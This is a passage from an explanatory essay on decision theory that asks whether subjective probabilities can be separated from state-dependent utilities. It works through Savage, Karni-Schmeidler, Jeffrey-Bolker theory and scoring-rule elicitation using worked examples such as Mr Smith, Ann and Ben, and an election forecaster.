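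The usual statement that Savage's postulates yield a unique probability is therefore too strong. Suppose the devastated husband's wife could make a full recovery, make a partial recovery or die, and he values money equally after either kind of recovery. If he thinks a full recovery is twice as likely as a partial one, his bets will be consistent with probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, but also with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, because they fix only the ratio between the first two numbers.

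Even that ratio depends on money being worth the same after both kinds of recovery. If its worth might differ, as in the downhearted husband's case, any positive probabilities are consistent with the choices. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference is that the agent gives a non-null event a probability above zero. This inference does not require P3 or P4.

### What does Savage's theorem prove?

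Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his postulates, exactly one probability distribution combined with a state-independent utility reproduces them. His proof does not show that the agent's utility is state-independent.

If we assume that the downhearted husband's utility is state-independent, his bets imply exactly one probability, but it isn't the one he holds. Similarly, x² = 9 has exactly one positive solution, but someone who knows only that x² = 9 cannot conclude that x is 3, because x could also be −3.

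Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that Savage's probability is unique only under the implicit assumption that constant acts have constant utility. The axioms do not imply this assumption, so it has no behavioural content. Even if a person has psychologically real beliefs that a probability can measure, infinitely many probabilities would still be consistent with their preferences. In a later example, *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) finds that Savage's theory applies only after an outside probability measure replaces weights that vary with the state.

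The same gap appears when researchers test choices for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) tests whether some belief and utility function can jointly explain an AI model's choices under uncertainty. It uses a condition that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito derived in 2015 for a finite set of purchases at known prices. Choices meet this condition if and only if they are consistent with maximising expected utility under some belief that gives every state a positive probability and some utility function that is not risk-seeking.

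Suppose a model divides a budget between tickets that pay if it rains and tickets that pay if it is sunny, and it always spends 60 per cent on rain, whatever the prices. These choices fit a 0.6 probability of rain and a utility equal to the logarithm of the payout, because an agent with logarithmic utility divides its budget in proportion to its probabilities. They also fit a 0.5 probability of rain and a logarithmic utility that is multiplied by 1.5 when it rains, since 0.5 × 1.5/(0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. The choices pass the consistency test, but the model could hold either belief.

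Before Savage, Frank Ramsey tried to start from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself. If the agent were also equally willing to stake a prize on the event or against it, the event would have a probability of 1/2, and Ramsey could measure everything else from there. Some of his followers define such an event by the agent's willingness to swap the two sides of a bet. Baccelli objects that this doesn't solve the problem, because the same willingness fits other probabilities too. Ramsey's own definition doesn't solve it either, since bets cannot show whether the agent cares about the event itself.

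### Can decision theorists settle it by convention?

A decision theorist could accept all this and still use the state-independent solution whenever one exists. It is simple, and once we decide what counts as a payoff, it gives a single answer. It also predicts the agent's choices among acts as well as any alternative. Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

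Baccelli replies that simplicity is a poor defence of state-independent utility. A theorist may reasonably keep a simple assumption that fits the data only roughly if the theory depends on it. But once the agent satisfies the postulates, no choice among acts could be evidence for or against state-independent utility, so the assumption doesn't approximate anything in the data. It also seems to be needed only for inferring beliefs from bets, not for economics as a whole.

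The convention also doesn't always narrow the candidates to one. The agent with dollars and yen has a state-independent solution in each currency, and the two imply different beliefs. Someone has to decide which currency has constant value before applying the convention, and the bets don't determine that.

If we define "belief" as whatever probability the state-independent solution contains, the agent with two currencies would change its beliefs whenever we changed the currency of the bets, even if it had learned nothing about the exchange rate. According to Tsakas, roughly this definition took hold because early decision theorists wanted to predict choices and give subjective probability a sound definition, and the state-independent solution did both. Researchers who later wanted to measure people's actual beliefs took the same probability to be the correct one.

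Tsakas thinks we can reasonably assume state-independent utility when measuring someone's actual beliefs only if we are confident that they have no stakes in which state occurs. The assumption is easy to accept for a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. But it is much harder to defend when researchers want to know what people believe about their health, the value of their home or the guilt of a defendant, as they often do. Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy, a second uncertain variable that the person doesn't care about once they know the state.

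## Does the separation matter if behaviour stays the same?

It doesn't matter for predicting choices among acts. The person on the way to the park gave rain a probability of 0.5. If we multiply each of their utilities by the probability of its state, we get:

| Payoff | Value in rain | Value in sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ice cream | 2 | 2 |

Adding one number from each column gives the expected utility of any act, such as 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 for the umbrella. The table doesn't contain the probability of rain, but a shopkeeper doesn't need it to predict what the person will buy.

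Each column is a state-indexed value function, V(x, s) = p(s) · u(x, s). In *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, Peter Wakker and Horst Zank propose using V without trying to separate it into probability and utility.

They start from a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. Suppose payoffs are sums of money, there are finitely many states, and at least three of them are not null. An agent ranks acts by a sum of continuous state-indexed values, which rise with money in every non-null state, if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. They are complete and transitive, they are continuous, they favour more money in every non-null state, and they obey Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two acts give the same payoffs in some event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those payoffs are.

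Wakker and Zank extend the theorem to infinitely many states. They find the value of a complicated act by bounding it above and below with the values of simpler acts, similar to how integration bounds the area under a curve with rectangles.

Hill (2010), in *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework*, requires neither P3 nor P4. He values an act by adding up the values of its state-payoff pairs, and considers this as useful as Savage's theory for many economic applications. He does represent beliefs separately in *Living without state-independence of utilities*, which derives a probability, a state-independent utility and an extra factor for how states and payoffs interact.

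Working without the separation also rules out some familiar assumptions. Economists often assume constant risk aversion, under which adding $10 to every payoff of a gamble adds $10 to the sure amount the agent would accept in its place. Wakker and Zank prove that if an agent in their theory has this property, a state-independent utility fits its preferences. Adding this assumption for convenience therefore brings back a definite probability, which may not be the one the agent believes.

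### What learning changes

Ann and Ben live beside a river that may flood. Ben thinks a flood is more likely than Ann does, but a dollar would be worth less to him after one because the shops would be shut:

| | Chance of a flood | Value of a dollar if it floods | Value of a dollar if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 2/3 | 2 |

For both of them, probability times value is 0.5 in each state. They will each pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the river floods, and they rank every other bet the same way.

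Suppose a gauge upstream sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 if a flood is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. Ann expects the alarm with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and Ben with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the alarm sounds, Ann's probability of a flood rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and Ben's to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

They still make the same bets. After the alarm, the weight of a dollar in each state is:

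| | If it floods | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.75 × 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.4 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then divides Ann's weights by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.7. Dividing all of a person's weights by the same number doesn't change how they rank acts, so both will now pay 67 cents for the ticket.

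The same holds for any evidence, provided both people agree on how probable it is in each state (its likelihoods). An observer can update the state-indexed values by multiplying them by these likelihoods, without knowing anyone's prior. Wakker and Zank conclude that the sure-thing principle matters more to Bayesian updating than prior probabilities do.

Bets on the alarm don't reveal the difference either. Ben thinks it will sound with probability 0.7, but he will pay only 60 cents, the same as Ann, for a ticket that returns $1 if it does. He will pay no more because the alarm is more likely to sound when a flood is coming, which is when he values money less.

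Ann expects the alarm in about six years out of ten and Ben in about seven, so counting alarms over a long record of similar years would help to show who is right. The economist Jay Lu has developed a method for recovering an agent's beliefs from how its choices vary with its information.

In *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, Robert Nau (1995) argues that an analyst can identify a person's best decision from their betting rates on small gambles alone, even though the value of money distorts the probabilities we infer from those gambles. The best decision is the one that avoids arbitrage, also called a Dutch book.

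Economists call these betting rates risk-neutral probabilities. Ann's and Ben's rate for a flood is 0.5 before the alarm, and applying Bayes' rule to that rate gives the correct 67 cents afterwards. Nau showed in 2005 that this works without identifying anyone's "true" prior if, once we know whether there will be a flood, the person neither cares about the signal itself nor can influence it. If the alarm's noise would force Ben to pay for a hotel, a dollar might be worth more to him whenever it sounded, and the calculation could give the wrong price.

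### When the two factors matter

Baccelli calls working with state-indexed values a "radical response", because it replaces the goal of identifying beliefs with that of predicting behaviour. Sometimes we want to know what a person believes so that we can make our own decision. Mr Smith might be a surgeon who knows the operation well, and his wife might want his opinion before deciding whether to have it. His betting rate would not tell her what he thinks of her chances. Insurers also need expert opinion on catastrophes too rare to have left much data. If they used Ben's betting rate as a flood forecast, they would plan for an even chance when he thinks the chance is three in four.

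The two factors also matter when an agent can influence the state. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100, and sandbags would cut the chance of a flood by 0.1. Money is worth the same to Ann whether or not there is a flood, so if she cares only about money, she will pay nothing for sandbags. For Ben, the average value of a dollar would rise from 1 to 1.13, so he would pay nearly $12.

If Ann also dreaded the flood itself, she would pay for sandbags too. Her dread would affect what she does to prevent a flood, but not how she bets. An observer who knew all of Ann's and Ben's bets still could not predict who would buy the sandbags.

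Another difficulty arises when an agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli retells Drèze's example of an archer who is offered $100 for missing a target. He may take the bet and miss on purpose, so his choice shows little about how well he thinks he can shoot. This is moral hazard, and it can occur even if he values money the same way whether he hits or misses. If he were such a bad loser that he wouldn't care about any prize after a miss, his utility would also be state-dependent. Baccelli also cites Karni's 2008 work on strategic settings that unfold over time, where Savage's state-independent solution can fail to predict behaviour.

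Suppose instead that Ann and Ben decide to bet together. They adopt a hydrologist's forecast of 0.5, put their utilities on a common scale and average them. A dollar is then worth 5/6 to the pair if the river floods and 3/2 if it doesn't, so they should pay about 36 cents for a $1 ticket on a flood. An adviser who inferred from their identical bets that Ben had the same utilities as Ann would tell them to pay 50 cents.

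The hydrologist's forecast would also reveal a difference between them if they bet separately. If both come to believe the chance of a flood is 0.5, Ann will still pay 50 cents, but Ben's price will fall to 25 cents. This doesn't contradict the result about updating, which assumed that both give the evidence the same likelihoods. Here the likelihoods differ, because Ben has to treat the forecast as evidence against a flood, while for Ann it confirms what she already thought.

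Someone who wants to correct an agent's behaviour therefore needs to know whether it is misinformed or has unwanted aims. Suppose an AI agent managing a dam acts like Ben, and its developers think it prepares too little for floods. Showing it accurate flood statistics would make it prepare even less, because overestimating the chance of a flood partly made up for how little it valued what happens in one.

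### Are beliefs more than betting rates?

Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, defends what he calls the impossibility of measuring beliefs, and makes the absence of arbitrage his most basic requirement of rationality. He doubts whether we can measure people's probabilities separately from what money is worth to them. This is easy to confuse with de Finetti's slogan that "probability does not exist". *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"* (Costa, 2026) argues that de Finetti meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world, so people could still have probabilities in their minds.

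One reply is that a belief is a feeling of confidence, which a person can have whether or not anyone can infer it from bets. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects this account because it makes the rules of Bayesian decision theory hard to explain. There is no obvious reason why the intensity of a feeling should obey the axioms of probability. The book instead proposes defining an agent's degrees of belief partly by the choices it is disposed to make, given its goals.

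Ann and Ben have different dispositions even though they make the same bets, so their matching bets are not enough for that definition to support Nau. Ben will buy sandbags when Ann won't, and he will change his bets when he accepts the hydrologist's forecast. Their beliefs are hidden only from an observer who considers just their bets on events they can't influence.

Nau's doubt still has some force, because the additional behaviour can also have more than one explanation. Ben might buy sandbags because money would be worth more to him in a dry year or because he dreads a flood. We would have to know his reason before we could infer his belief from the purchase.

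### Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Savage assigned probabilities to states and utilities to payoffs. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigned both to propositions, such as "it rains", "I take an umbrella" and "I take an umbrella and it rains". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability U, which is how good the agent expects things to be if the proposition is true. Preferring A to B means finding A better news than B.

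If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the probability-weighted average of theirs:

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The theory handles state-dependent utility without special treatment. "$100 and she lives" and "$100 and she dies" are different propositions, and Mr Smith can give them any desirabilities he likes. He also doesn't have to rank the impossible acts that Savage's redescription created, because "she lives" in a state where she dies is a contradiction, and contradictions have no desirability in the theory. An agent can even assign probabilities to its own actions.

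Preferences still don't determine a unique probability. We can choose numbers a, b, c and d and replace P and U with

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · U(A) + d)

U′(A) = (a · U(A) + b) / (c · U(A) + d).

The new pair gives the same ranking of propositions if ad − bc is positive, c · U(A) + d is positive for every proposition A, and c · U(A) + d equals 1 when A is certain to be true.

For example, suppose tomorrow will bring a storm, drizzle or sun. If we set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, we get:

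| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Drizzle or sun | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Drizzle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Storm or sun | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Storm or drizzle | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Storm | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both columns of desirabilities give the same ranking. But a storm and sun are equally likely under P, while sun is three times as likely as a storm under P′. The original pair of probabilities and desirabilities could belong to a realist, and the new pair to an optimist who minds storms more.

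This leaves much less freedom than rescaling utilities state by state, which allowed any positive probabilities. Here, the new probability of a proposition depends on how desirable it was, so propositions with the same desirability keep the same relative probabilities. For instance, drizzle and "storm or sun" both have a desirability of 0 and are equally likely under P, so they are also equally likely under P′.

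The probability becomes unique if there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. A positive c would then give a sufficiently terrible proposition a negative probability, and a negative c would do the same to a sufficiently wonderful one, so c must be 0, which leaves every probability unchanged. Letting the agent judge directly which of two propositions is more likely also removes the ambiguity. The realist would then call a storm and sun equally likely, and the optimist would not.

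### Is probability partly a measure of caring?

Jeffrey-Bolker theory has supporters in agent foundations, the study of beliefs, goals and rational choice in idealised agents. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses it to argue against defining utility as a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that scored whole histories of the universe would never finish checking a history in which the agent never pressed the button. An agent that assigns desirabilities directly to propositions needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, and it can lower that probability each day it doesn't press it.

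A reviewer commenting beneath the essay agrees that tying an agent's goals to a particular physics is a problem, since the agent's understanding of physics may change. However, the reviewer thinks Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify a language for the propositions or how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also points to another approach that keeps utility functions, and doubts that agents need uncomputable ones.

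The transformation has also encouraged a bolder idea, that probability is partly a measure of how much an agent cares about a possibility. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, has suggested that we can understand probability as an aspect of an agent's decision procedure. If that procedure is already fixed, the agent's probabilities and utilities both help determine how it ranks its options, and the transformation changes both without changing the ranking. We therefore can't tell from the ranking which numbers are information about the world and which are values. If the agent gives a flood a weight of 0.75, it could be counting what happens in a flood three times as heavily as what happens otherwise.

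Some versions of the argument assume that every possible world exists. In that case, the weights represent how much the agent cares about each world. They can't be the probabilities that each world is the real one, because all of the worlds are real.

If an agent's preferences stay fixed, any change in its probabilities requires a matching change in its utilities. An agent that became more optimistic without changing its utilities would start to make different choices.

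One objection is that beliefs should respond to evidence, whereas how much we care about something need not. Defenders can reply that Bayes' rule updates either kind of weight equally well, as it did with Ann's and Ben's state-indexed values. But that update also used the 0.8 and 0.4 chances that the alarm would sound, which look like ordinary beliefs about a gauge. Wakker and Zank infer such likelihoods from how an observation changes an agent's preferences, but they leave open when the inferred likelihoods would match the objective ones.

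The argument also depends on starting with a finished decision procedure. Someone still working out how to act doesn't yet have a complete set of preferences to derive probabilities from, and has to begin with what the world is like. Ben can look up how often the river has flooded, and if it floods one year in two, he has good reason to lower his probability of 0.75. But he couldn't learn from any record of the river that he cares too much about the dry years.

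## What can stated preferences over hypothetical options reveal?

The simplest way to find out how likely Ben thinks a flood is would be to ask him. An interviewer could show him a spinner that is partly red, ask whether a flood or the spinner stopping on red is more likely, and adjust the red part until he called the two equally likely. If red then covered three quarters of the spinner, his probability of a flood would be 0.75. Because the question involves no money, it doesn't matter that a dollar would be worth less to Ben after a flood.

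In 1970 the statistician Morris DeGroot based a theory of probability on judgments like these. He took the relation "at least as likely as" between events to be basic, instead of inferring it from bets. He also assumed that a person can compare any event with the outcomes of an evenly spread experiment such as the spinner. If the person's judgments are consistent, exactly one assignment of probabilities to events fits them.

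The answer's reliability depends on Ben understanding the question and answering honestly. He might take "more likely" to mean "more worrying", or play down the risk because he is trying to sell his house. Baccelli adds that economists infer beliefs from preferences partly to make sure they find the beliefs a person is ready to act on. Ben's answer may not reveal those beliefs, because he stakes nothing on it.

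### Detecting a false report

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to be honest, but the payment is a bet, so it brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) uses elections as its main example, since Democrats and Republicans usually report very different probabilities that a given candidate will win. They may really disagree, or each side may be exaggerating its own candidate's chances.

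A common payment scheme, the binarized scoring rule, turns the reported probability r into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In one version, the chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Suppose a Democrat thinks her candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Reporting 40 per cent gives her a 76 per cent chance of the prize, and any other report gives her a lower chance.

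But suppose the prize would be worth twice as much to her if her candidate won, because she would spend it celebrating with friends. She now does best to report a higher number. Tsakas shows that

reported odds = true odds × g,

where g is the value of the prize if the candidate wins, relative to its value if the candidate loses. Her true odds are 2 to 3, so she reports odds of 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent. She calls her candidate the favourite while expecting a defeat.

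Tsakas's test adds a single question. The experimenter needs some action that would make the event more likely, such as donating to the candidate's campaign, and offers the Democrat a choice between two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | Prize and donation | Neither |
| Hedging option | Prize only | Donation only |

If the donation would raise her probability of a win from 0.4 to 0.5, the prize is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to her with the donation and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 without it. So she picks the risky option, and Tsakas proves that anyone who picks it has overstated the probability. Someone who picks the hedging option has understated it, and someone who is indifferent has reported it correctly. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the donation would help, only that the Democrat thinks it would. Her wish to see the candidate win doesn't affect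 the choice either, because both options trigger the donation half the time.

The donation must not matter to the respondent in any other way. Tsakas gives the example of an economist hoping to publish a paper in a top journal. The experimenter could recommend the paper to the editor, but this wouldn't work if the economist objects to lobbying. The experimenter should also pay for either the report or the coin flip, chosen at random, so that the prospect of a donation doesn't distort the report.

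The test detects only one kind of false report. Tsakas mentions "cheerleading", in which people use their answers to express support for their side. Someone might enjoy predicting victory for her party but value the prize equally whoever won. She would exaggerate her party's chances but be indifferent between the coin flips, so the test would miss the exaggeration. The test also gives only the direction of the error, so the experimenter would have to know g to correct the Democrat's report.

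### Stipulating the probabilities

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a way to measure how much payoffs are worth to an agent in different states. The agent ranks prize-state lotteries, which are hypothetical options in which a chance device with stated probabilities picks both the payoff and the state. For Mr Smith, one such option is "a 30 per cent chance that she lives and you have $100, and a 70 per cent chance that she dies and you have nothing". Because the option specifies the probabilities, his ranking depends only on his utilities, not on his opinion of the operation. This works only if the agent accepts the stated probabilities, which has to be checked separately for a language model.

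Karni and Schmeidler use the example of a football fan to explain these lotteries. The fan can watch a game in an open stadium or on television at home. If the forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of rain, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15 per cent chance of watching there in the rain and an 85 per cent chance of watching there in good weather. The fan can say what he would do before he hears the forecast, and might plan to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10 per cent. The method also asks him for stranger comparisons, such as whether he would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home in good weather.

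Prize-state lotteries are all possible, unlike most of the acts that result from Savage's redescription of payoffs. The chance device picks the state and the payoff together, so the two can't conflict.

### Recovering Mr Smith's belief

The downhearted husband thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, but he bets as if her chance were two in three because money would be worth half as much to him if she died. To find his utilities, the decision theorist asks him to rank four outcomes. He ranks "$100 and she lives" first and "$0 and she dies" last, and the decision theorist assigns them utilities of 1,000 and 0.

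The decision theorist then compares the other two outcomes with gambles between the best and the worst. Mr Smith is indifferent between "$0 and she lives" and a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome, so "$0 and she lives" has a utility of 900. He is indifferent between "$100 and she dies" and a 5 per cent chance of the best outcome, so "$100 and she dies" has a utility of 50.

| Payoff | Utility if she lives | Utility if she dies |
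|---|---|---|
| $0 | 900 | 0 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 50 |

The $100 adds 100 units if she lives and 50 if she dies. The table also shows how much he dreads her death, which his bets could not reveal. In this table, every outcome in which she lives is better than every outcome in which she dies. Peter Fishburn's 1973 theory, which also allowed for state-dependent utility, ruled out such cases. Karni and Schmeidler wanted to include them because they are typical of life insurance.

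Next, the decision theorist offers real bets. Mr Smith is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if his wife dies and a ticket that gives him a coin flip for $100 if she lives. A ticket that pays $100 for certain if she lives is therefore worth twice as much to him as one that pays $100 if she dies. This 2-to-1 ratio combines his beliefs with his utilities. Dividing by the utility of the prize, which is 100 if she lives and 50 if she dies, gives 2/100 for survival and 1/50 for death. These are equal, so he gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

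The same division works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. In this table, the devastated husband also gives his wife an even chance:

| Husband | Value of a $100 bet on survival | Value of a $100 bet on death | Value of $100 if she lives | Value of $100 if she dies | Recovered chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downhearted | 50 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Cautious | 20 | 8 | 100 | 10 | 1/5 |
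| Ascetic | 67 | −33 | 100 | −100 | 2/3 |
| Devastated | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Unknown |

For the cautious husband, the calculations give 20/100 = 0.2 and 8/10 = 0.8. For the ascetic husband, the minus signs cancel. For the devastated husband, the calculation for death gives 0/0, which is undefined.

### The consistency axiom

Dividing one ranking by the other makes sense only if both reflect the same tastes. Karni and Schmeidler ensure this with a consistency axiom. The axiom applies to pairs of prize-state lotteries that give every state a positive probability and differ only in what they offer in one state.

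Suppose two lotteries each give a 50 per cent chance that Mr Smith's wife lives and he gets nothing. In the other 50 per cent she dies, and he gets $36 under one lottery and a coin flip for $100 under the other. Without the stipulated probabilities, these become two ordinary acts, "$36 if she dies" and "a coin flip for $100 if she dies", both with nothing if she lives. The axiom requires him to rank the acts in the same order as the lotteries, unless her death is null. If he took the coin flip in one case and the $36 in the other, no single utility function could explain both choices.

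The axiom lets us extract the probability. Write u(x, s) for the utility from the prize-state lotteries and w(x, s) for the value of payoff x in state s that we infer from the ranking of acts. Within a non-null state, u and w order all lotteries over payoffs in the same way, so they can differ only in scale and starting point:

w(x, s) = c(s) · u(x, s) + d(s), with c(s) greater than zero.

Like b(s) in the Anscombe-Aumann framework, d(s) has no effect on choices. The scale c(s) measures how much the state counts beyond what the payoffs are worth there. Dividing by the total gives the agent's probability:

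p(s) = c(s) / Σ c(t),

where the sum runs over all the states t, and c is zero for a null state.

Karni and Schmeidler's theorem covers a finite number of states and payoffs. It assumes that both rankings satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and the consistency axiom, and that the agent is not indifferent among all acts. Under these assumptions, some probability and utility together reproduce both rankings. The utility is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The probability is unique if, in every state, the agent prefers some payoff to another.

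In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used the same approach to prove a uniqueness theorem, in the paper that contains the dollar and yen example. Their agent also compares lotteries in different states. Their consistency axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries within each non-null state in the same order as when it chooses among acts. Under these conditions, only one probability distribution over the states fits both rankings. The agent with two currencies could then tell us which one has constant value. If we stipulated that the three states were equally likely, it wouldn't care which state it won a dollar in, but it would rather win 100 yen in the first state than in the third.

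### A less demanding question

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, ask the agent to suppose a single probability distribution and rank acts on that basis. The decision theorist might ask Mr Smith, "Suppose her chance of survival were exactly one half. Which bets would you prefer?" Mr Smith would again be indifferent between $100 if she dies and a coin flip for $100 if she lives. Both states are equally likely by stipulation, so $100 must be worth twice as much to him if she lives. Combined with his real bets, this implies that he actually believes her chance of survival is 1/2.

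Mr Smith never has to compare outcomes that presuppose different probabilities, but the method no longer guarantees a unique answer. Suppose the decision theorist had stipulated an 80 per cent chance that his wife would survive. With the utilities in the table, Mr Smith should value a bet on survival at 0.8 × 100 = 80 and a bet on death at 0.2 × 50 = 10, a ratio of 8 to 1. If he answered as though the ratio were 4 to 1, the decision theorist would conclude that money was worth the same to him in both states, and that he actually put his wife's chance of survival at 2/3.

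Each set of answers could satisfy the 1983 axioms on its own, because the axioms don't connect his answers under one stipulated probability to those under another. In 2000 Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin drew attention to this problem in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*. They showed that the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, whereas the earlier method, with its larger set of comparisons, determines the agent's belief uniquely.

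### Impossible, or not worth caring about?

We could not use bets to distinguish the devastated husband from a man who is certain that his wife will live, but we can ask each of them a hypothetical question, "Supposing she died, would you rather have $100 or nothing?" The man who is certain she will live would rather have the $100, while the devastated husband is indifferent.

In Baccelli's terms, her death is cognitively null for the first man and conatively null for the devastated husband. Combining the two rankings gives four cases:

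| | Indifferent to payoffs in the hypothetical lotteries | Not indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent to payoffs in ordinary acts** | Conatively null: probability unknown | Cognitively null: probability zero |
| **Not indifferent** | The consistency axiom excludes this | Not null: probability above zero |

The method can't reveal the devastated husband's belief. Karni and Schmeidler show that in a case like his, the probability of the state in which he doesn't care what he wins could be any number from zero up to, but not including, one. Knowing how much he dreads his wife's death doesn't help, because no bet changes how bad it would be for him. The theorem still fixes the relative probabilities of all the other states. If his wife could make a full or a partial recovery, the method would show how likely he thinks one is compared with the other, even if he valued money differently after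 each. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the theorem and includes the same limit on what can be learned in its main result.

### Are these preferences real?

Mr Smith will never have to choose between "$0 and she lives" and "$100 and she dies". Baccelli traces the problem with such comparisons to the probabilities in each option. If both options contain the probabilities that Mr Smith actually believes, choosing between them is like choosing between ordinary acts. If both contain some other probability, such as 80 per cent, he can say what he would choose if he believed it. But if one option makes his wife's survival certain and the other makes her death certain, he could not face both under any single set of beliefs. Baccelli calls these "impossible choices", though each option is possible by itself.

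Karni and Schmeidler admitted that it is hard to imagine a real situation with such a choice, but replied that people often reveal similar preferences when they can change the odds. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land has chosen between two prospects with different chances of survival. The example makes the comparisons easier to understand, but Mr Smith's comparisons still can't be observed because he has no influence on the operation.

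Karni and Safra (2016), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, apply the method of stating preferences over hypothetical options to a person's moods. Someone might prefer listening to Beethoven's Ninth in a good mood to listening to Mozart's Requiem when depressed. People can't usually choose their mood, so Karni and Safra concede that such preferences "can only be expressed verbally".

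If the decision theorist has to rely on what Mr Smith says, it would be simpler to ask him directly about his wife's chances. Baccelli answers that the hypothetical method still uses real bets for part of its evidence, so the belief it recovers is at least partly one that Mr Smith acts on. But any mistake in his hypothetical answers carries over into that belief. He was indifferent between "$100 and she dies" and a 5 per cent chance of the best outcome. If he had said 4 per cent, the recovered probability of survival would have been 44 per cent instead of 50. The stakes make such errors likely, since few people could say whether $100 is worth a 4 or a 5 per cent chance of saving their wife.

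Karni and Mongin defend hypothetical preferences by questioning whether ordinary preferences are immune to the same criticisms. Savage's theory also relies on acts that nobody could offer, and Karni and Schmeidler had already noted that critics objected to his constant acts for this reason. The comparison is partly fair, because Savage's followers can hardly object to imagined options in general if they ask Mr Smith to imagine such acts. But many ordinary acts are available, and a decision theorist can check at least some of Mr Smith's answers about them by offering them to him.

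Karni and Mongin also consider agents like the downhearted husband, whose preferences satisfy the Anscombe-Aumann axioms. The Anscombe-Aumann method would imply that he gives his wife a two-thirds chance, and the Karni-Schmeidler method would imply one half. Karni and Mongin argue that the Karni-Schmeidler probability is the one that represents the agent's beliefs.

Baccelli goes further and claims that any complete solution must use preferences that are not choices, at least when the agent cannot influence the event. Choices among acts can't reveal the downhearted husband's belief, so Savage's followers assume state-independent utility. Karni and Schmeidler instead ask Mr Smith to compare "$50 and she lives" with "$50 and she dies". In their framework, assuming state-independent utility means assuming that he is indifferent between the two, which is also a preference that no choice could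 reveal.

Baccelli's argument is less conclusive for agents like the cautious and ascetic husbands, whose choices do violate Savage's postulates. He relies on the agent with four different utilities, and he knows of no theorem that can recover that agent's belief from choices alone. Someone could still prove such a theorem, and Baccelli says only that a full solution of this kind seems unlikely.

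Evidence from outside ordinary betting can also come from real choices. The Democrat chooses between Tsakas's two coin flips, and her choice shows whether the prize is worth more to her if her candidate wins. This is possible because the experimenter can influence the election, even though the Democrat can't.

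## What can actual choices reveal when more than simple bets is observed?

The most popular way to pay people for accurate forecasts is the quadratic scoring rule, which gives them a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error. Someone who is risk-neutral and has no stake in the event earns the most on average by reporting exactly what they believe.

The woman whose husband is paralysed does have a stake. Tsakas shows that the quadratic rule distorts her report just as the binarized rule distorted the Democrat's. She reports her true odds multiplied by g, the value of a dollar to her if he recovers relative to its value if he doesn't.

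If she gives him a 50 per cent chance, her indifference to the insurance against his staying paralysed implies that g is 9, so she reports odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If she gives him a 10 per cent chance, g must be 81, and the odds she reports are 1/9 × 81, which is again 9 to 1. She will report 90 per cent whatever she believes, provided she is indifferent to the insurance.

This happens because every report pays one amount if he recovers and another if he doesn't, so choosing a report is just another choice among acts. According to Tsakas, almost all other payment schemes have the same flaw.

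Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that an expert's other stakes in an event can also distort the probabilities we elicit. Suppose a financial analyst thinks a share is equally likely to rise or fall. She will have $200,000 if it rises and $100,000 if it falls, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. An extra dollar is worth half as much to her if the share rises, so when the payments are small she reports odds of 1 to 2 for a rise, or a probability of 33 per cent. Her tastes don't depend on the share price, but she looks like an agent with state-dependent utility to anyone who can't see her portfolio.

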